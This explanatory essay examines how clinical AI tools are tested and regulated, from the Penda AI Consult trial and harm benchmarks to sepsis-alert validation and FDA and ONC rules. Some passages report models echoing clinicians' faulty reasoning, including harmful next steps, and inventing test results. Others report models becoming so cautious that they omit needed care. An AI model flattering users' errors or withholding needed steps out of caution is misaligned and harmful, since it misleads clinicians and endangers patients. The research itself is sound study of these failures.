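The best evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads their notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must open and acknowledge a red alert, but they can reject its advice.

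AI Consult runs on GPT-4o, a general model that Penda did not train further. Penda's clinical staff taught it through written instructions, which contain local guidelines and examples of what should get each colour.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool. The study's figures imply that these physicians would find a treatment error in more than half of visits without it. Yet only 4.3% of patients in the group without the tool later said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% in the group with it, a difference that chance could explain. Many common illnesses pass whatever the treatment, so a model trained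 on physicians' ratings would learn something very different from one trained on whether patients recovered.

The result also depended on the rater. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the visits instead of physicians, it found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. It may have detected improvements that the physicians missed, or it may have rated notes more favorably when a similar model had influenced them.

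Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026. They randomly gave it to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who together saw 9,691 enrolled patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

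Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the difference because the trial randomised officers rather than patients, which left the groups unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

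Experts who read 2,000 of the records were much more positive. With AI, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the notes. NIHR Birmingham BRC put this improvement in the title of its press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

One explanation is that care improved but the trial was too small or too short to detect the benefit. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant whose heart defect a clinical officer says she would have missed without AI Consult. If she had sent the infant home, the harm might not have appeared within 14 days.

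The other explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. The trial also found no clear difference in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or whether people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. Both explanations may be partly true. Either way, a developer who relied on the experts' ratings would have called the tool a success, which the main outcome doesn't confirm.

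The experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The trial identified no serious harm caused by the tool, but it was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Harm from what the answer leaves out

Tests on written cases can include a much larger number of dangerous situations than a trial can. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Three physicians rated a long list of possible actions for each case. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action, and an error of omission if it leaves out an important action.

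In results from mid-2026, language models and clinical AI tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice.

These percentages don't mean that up to a quarter of patients would be harmed. A program graded the answers, and it often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without help. But a doctor who assumes the answer is complete won't add them, and a missing step is harder to notice than a wrong one, including for the clinicians who rate answers during training.

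*IatroBench* (2026) measured the two kinds of harm separately in six models. The table shows average scores for four of them; higher scores mean more harm.

| Model | Harm from omissions | Harm from bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.2 gave the least harmful advice of the four but left out more than Mistral Large did. A model can therefore become very careful to avoid harmful advice without giving more complete answers. Caution can't explain all the omissions, though, because Llama 4 Maverick did badly on both measures. Because a Claude Opus model did the scoring, another judge needs to confirm Claude Opus's low omission score.

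One of Wu and colleagues' cases shows a language model giving bad cancer advice. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, called a cautious second attempt reasonable and advised giving the next infusion slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction. Gemini's advice resembles Watson's recommendation of bevacizumab for a man with severe bleeding. But Gemini also warned that the next reaction could be worse, which gives a doctor more reason to question the plan than a green label would.

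Clinical tools that search medical literature before answering had the lowest rates of severe error. The makers of two such tools, AMBOSS and Doximity, each claimed first place, although the differences among these tools were not significant.

### Do the older failures return?

Language models can learn label bias from both text and ratings. Case notes leave out the illnesses that doctors missed, and a doctor who tends to miss the same illnesses may approve an answer that misses them too. Researchers can test for this directly by giving a model two cases that differ only in the patient's stated race or income and checking whether its advice changes.

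Wu and colleagues ran a broader version of this test. For each case, physicians chose ten changes that should not have affected the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model scored worse on the altered cases. But the score combines many kinds of change, so it can't show whether a patient's race or income affects the advice, or which groups would get worse advice.

Voice systems can also disadvantage some groups through speech recognition errors, which occur before the language model processes the words. Mukherjee and colleagues report that general Arabic speech recognition often has an error rate above 30% on medicine names. Hippocratic AI combines several recognisers to reduce such errors.

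Language models taught by clinicians still have a proxy target, because a clinician's approval stands in for the patient's benefit. Tests use proxies too. Mass General Brigham describes a study in which 21 models worked through 29 cases as information arrived in stages. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but every one failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses. A test that scored only the final answer would have missed this. On a newer triage test, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 73.5 points out of 100, according to Cortico, but the labels are based on how severe each disease usually is, not on a clinician's judgment of how urgent each case was.

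Deployment shift is a risk because most of the training data come from rich countries, as Agweyu and colleagues point out. Penda could at least add Kenyan guidelines to its instructions in plain language, whereas Watson needed new training cases. The trial can't show how well this would work in rural or public clinics, because Penda's clinics are private and urban.

With language models, the tool can also change while the patients stay the same. The Penda trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which newer models had surpassed by the time the results appeared. The way people use a product can also affect how well it performs. Clinical products did worse when Wu and colleagues entered cases by hand in April and May 2026 than in automated tests in May and June, wherever both results were available. Product updates between the two tests may explain the difference.

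### Failures that a risk score can't have

A language model can invent a blood test result, because its first training stage rewards likely text and a made-up result may look just like a real one. The kidney tool can't do this, though it can give a patient the wrong probability. Wu and colleagues cite research in which models confidently described medical images that nobody had given them.

Hippocratic AI guards against such errors by having its agent read important details, such as medicine names, back to the patient before recording them. In two audits of live calls in late 2025, reviewers corrected 0.12% and 0.17% of the fields in the agent's forms. In about 40% of the calls with an error, at least one of the errors came from the form-filling model itself. The rest involved misheard speech or faulty set-up.

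Language models also tend to agree with their users' mistakes. Training on ratings can encourage this, because a clinician who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models by adding a clinician's faulty reasoning to the case. The models' diagnoses became less accurate, and some models repeated harmful next steps the clinician suggested.

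The researchers reduced the problem by asking each model the same question several times and keeping only the steps that appeared in most of its answers. For 10 of the 21 models, this removed every repeated step that could have led to a death. The method can't remove a mistake that a model makes consistently.

A doctor who wants an independent second opinion could describe the patient without mentioning a suspected diagnosis. This is harder with a tool like AI Consult, which checks the diagnosis and treatment plan the clinical officer has already entered.

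## What has to be tested besides the training, and who requires it?

A hospital can check each assumption that training leaves untested. The seven tests below start with the cheapest, so that a poor tool fails before it affects patients. The stopping points are examples, and each hospital should choose its own before it sees results.

| Test | Assumption | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors read patient records and compare them with the label | The label records what the hospital wants to know | The label misses more than a quarter of the cases that doctors find |
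| Silent trial on live data | Local patients and inputs resemble those in the developer's test | Sensitivity could plausibly be below 60% |
| Count only alerts from before staff suspected the illness | Alerts tell staff something new | The tool finds no more cases than random selection would |
| Compare groups of patients | The average result holds for everyone | The tool clearly does worse for one group |
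| Count alerts per shift | Staff have time to check them | Alerts often outnumber the checks staff can make |
| Compare patients with and without the alert | Acting on it helps | Treatment is no faster, or harm outweighs benefit |
| Monitor the tool in use | Earlier results still hold | Alerts or missed cases pass a limit fixed in advance |

### The tests at an invented hospital

Suppose a hospital admits 20,000 patients a year and 800 of them (4%) have sepsis. A company offers it an alert that flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. These rates are close to those the FDA saw before it cleared Bayesian Health's device. Each year, the alert should flag 640 patients with sepsis and 1,920 without it, a total of about seven a day, and miss 160 patients with sepsis.

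First, doctors read old records without seeing the label or the score. Suppose the label misses 100 of the 800 cases because nobody treated them for sepsis. These cases are among the 19,300 patients labelled as not septic, so 400 of those patients' records chosen at random would contain about two. The hospital could instead use software to exclude patients with no sign of infection or organ damage. If that leaves 2,000 patients, including all 100 missed cases, 400 of their records would contain about 20. In Bayesian Health's study, which Innolitics reproduces, doctors also read some of the excluded records to check for real cases.

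The company had measured the alert's 80% sensitivity on labelled cases. If the alert flags 560 of the 700 labelled cases but only 20 of the other 100, its sensitivity across all 800 is 72.5%, and it misses 220 cases a year, or about four a week.

The hospital next runs a three-month silent trial, in which the alert runs but staff don't see it. The alert flags 145 of the 200 septic patients in that time. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 66% to 79%, but that whole range is above the minimum of 60%. The trial also shows how often inputs are missing. Bayesian Health simulated missing inputs at different rates, but a hospital has to run the tool on its own system to learn which blood tests arrive late there.

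The third test excludes alerts that came after staff had started testing for sepsis or treating it. Suppose that over a year this removes 290 of the 580 correctly flagged patients and 210 of the others. That leaves 2,000 flagged patients, 290 of whom have sepsis. A random selection of 2,000 patients would have included 80 with sepsis, so the alert passes. But it gives early warning of only 36% of sepsis cases, less than half of the 80% that the company advertised.

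Comparing groups takes more data. Suppose a fifth of the septic patients have cancer. In the silent trial, the alert flags 24 of these 40 patients (60%) and 121 of the other 160 (76%). Chance could produce this gap, so the hospital needs a longer trial. Bayesian Health found no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or ethnicity, but this is only weak reassurance for the same reason. Its study included 233 septic encounters. A group that made up a fifth of them would have had about 47, so the study could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points.

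If the longer trial shows that the gap was due to chance, the hospital can move on to the workload. The alert flags 2,500 patients a year, but it can flag the same patient more than once. Bayesian Health's device produced roughly two flags for each flagged encounter. At that rate, the hospital would get 5,000 alerts a year, or about seven per 12-hour shift. If alerts arrive at random, about a quarter of shifts will have nine or more. A nurse with time for only eight checks per shift couldn't handle those, so the hospital would need a second nurse on call or a higher threshold, which would mean repeating the earlier tests. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 830 hours a year, or nearly three hours for each of the 290 early warnings.

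Then the hospital has to find out whether patients benefit. Suppose staff act in time on 80% of the early warnings, and faster treatment cuts those patients' risk of death from 15% to 12%. The alert would save about seven lives a year, but the hospital couldn't detect this in its own death figures. If about 100 of its septic patients die each year, chance alone will often change the total by nine or ten.

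A trial could hide the alert for half of the patients and compare only those flagged before staff acted. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, it would need about 6,500 such patients, or a year's worth from 22 hospitals of this size. One hospital can still measure whether these patients get antibiotics sooner, and how many of the 1,920 flagged patients a year who don't have sepsis get antibiotics too. If one in ten does, that is 192 needless courses a year. Many doctors would accept that if the alert saved seven lives, but not if it saved none.

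Once the alert is in use, the hospital should expect about 48 newly flagged patients a week. It could pause the alert if the number stays above 70 or below 25 for two weeks, which would hardly ever happen by chance. The lower limit matters because nurses are unlikely to notice missing alerts. Doctors should also read a sample of records every three months, since a tool can get worse without sending more or fewer alerts. A named person needs the authority to switch the alert off.

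### How many hospitals test their tools

The American Hospital Association surveyed hospitals between April and September 2024. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that certifies medical records software, published the results in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. The survey found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and the table shows what those hospitals said about testing it.

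| What they evaluated | At least some models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Very few hospitals said they did no testing. But many didn't know whether they tested, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

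Healthcare Dive reported lower figures from an earlier Health Affairs study, in which 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. The difference between 61% and 82% does not reflect a real trend, because ONC's figure for 2023 was already 80%. The earlier study probably counted only hospitals that tested most of their models. By that standard, testing did become more common, with ONC's figures rising from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

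These figures probably overstate how well hospitals test their models. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and "predictive AI" includes programs that forecast missed appointments. The published results also don't show how hospitals tested for accuracy. A hospital that compared Epic's first sepsis alert with billing codes could have reported testing for accuracy without learning whether the alerts came before doctors acted. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models.

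### Which tools the FDA reviews

A 2016 law exempts some decision support software from the FDA's rules on medical devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information. Its recommendations must be for health professionals, and it must let them review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

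Programs that read mammograms or chest X-rays fail the first condition, so they count as devices. Sepsis alerts fail the last one, because the FDA says a professional making a time-critical decision may not be able to independently review the basis for an alert. A cancer adviser like Watson could be exempt if doctors had time to check its reasoning. But the studies Watson displayed might not have been enough for that check, because they didn't determine its recommendations.

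The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It had required exempt software to offer a list of options. It now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. National Law Review points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

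Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) calls the FDA's recent activity on digital health a significant shift, while Covington sees no fundamental deregulation in the new guidance. Covington is right about sepsis alerts, because the FDA still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device. But makers of tools that recommend a single treatment have gained freedom. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA did not ask for public comment before issuing the guidance, and that the guidance never specifically mentions AI. Makers of medical chatbots for doctors are therefore unsure which rules apply to them.

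The last of the four conditions also assumes that doctors who can review a recommendation will catch its errors, but in Jabbour's experiment, explanations did little to protect clinicians from the biased model's errors.

Sepsis software also has to meet special controls, which are requirements that the FDA sets for one type of device. Akin's *FDA Authorizes First AI-Enabled Test to Predict Sepsis* (2024) reports that the FDA required monitoring after launch when it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first such device, in April 2024. Bayesian Health says its own testing followed the relevant controls. Its application covered doctors' review of records, missing inputs, patient groups, ease of use, and a plan to monitor performance and report it to users. These items cover much of the list of seven tests, but the gaps on early warning and patients' outcomes remain.

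### What makers must disclose

Hospitals also need to know how developers built a tool, and American rules on this are about to loosen. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, certified records software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it. They include who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how its maker will monitor it. ONC calls this list a model card. Software makers also have to manage the risks of these tools.

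In October 2026 ONC issued a rule, HTI-5, that abolishes both requirements. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria for records software. The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC dropped many of its proposals but still removed the model card requirement.

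Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. The FDA's device rules and a federal rule against discrimination in health care also remain, but only the discrimination rule applies to tools exempt from FDA review.

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. Makers must manage risks, check their training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act mentions automation bias as something those people need to be aware of. Hospitals can't rely on these duties yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such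 as medical devices. Those laws apply in the meantime.

### Lighter or stricter rules?

ONC's case for lighter rules is partly about cost. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that developers will have more time to meet hospitals' and doctors' needs, and that lower barriers will bring in competitors and give buyers more choice. The $1.55 billion that the government expects HTI-5 to save covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of records software, welcomed several of the changes.

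ONC also says that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that the agency saw no demonstrated clinical usefulness in them. This is a good reason not to show busy nurses the cards. But most public comments opposed removing them, and according to Nonalgorithmic, some said the cards' main readers are the staff who buy tools and check their safety. If a card had stated that Epic's first sepsis model was trained on billing codes, those staff would have had a reason to question the model before switching it on.

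A stronger argument for lighter rules is that delay can lead to deaths. If the invented alert really saves seven lives a year at a hospital, a rule that delays it for a year leads to seven more deaths at every hospital that would have used it. But a useless alert would look much the same to each hospital, and its staff would spend 830 hours a year checking it.

Supporters of stricter rules can point to what regulators have found in Medicare's ongoing test of AI-assisted treatment approval in six states. Nonalgorithmic describes records from the first three months, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. Medicare's administrators had sent compliance demands to four of the six companies involved, over late decisions, apparently inaccurate refusals and other problems. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after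 clinicians reviewed them. The AI may have been designed to pass doubtful cases to people, so the increase doesn't mean that it was wrong about the other 22%. But without such records, nobody outside the programme would know how much the human review mattered.

The best division of work depends on who can run each test. Only the hospital can count its own alerts, find out which inputs arrive late and test the tool on its own patients, and an FDA review can't replace this. The developer knows what label the tool was trained to predict and can easily tell every buyer, so requiring disclosure makes sense even if few people read it. Hundreds of hospitals would also waste effort by repeating the same study of whether alerts come before doctors act. The case for a requirement is strongest for trials of patients' outcomes, because a hospital that would need 21 others can't run one alone, and a company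 whose product is already selling has little reason to pay for one.
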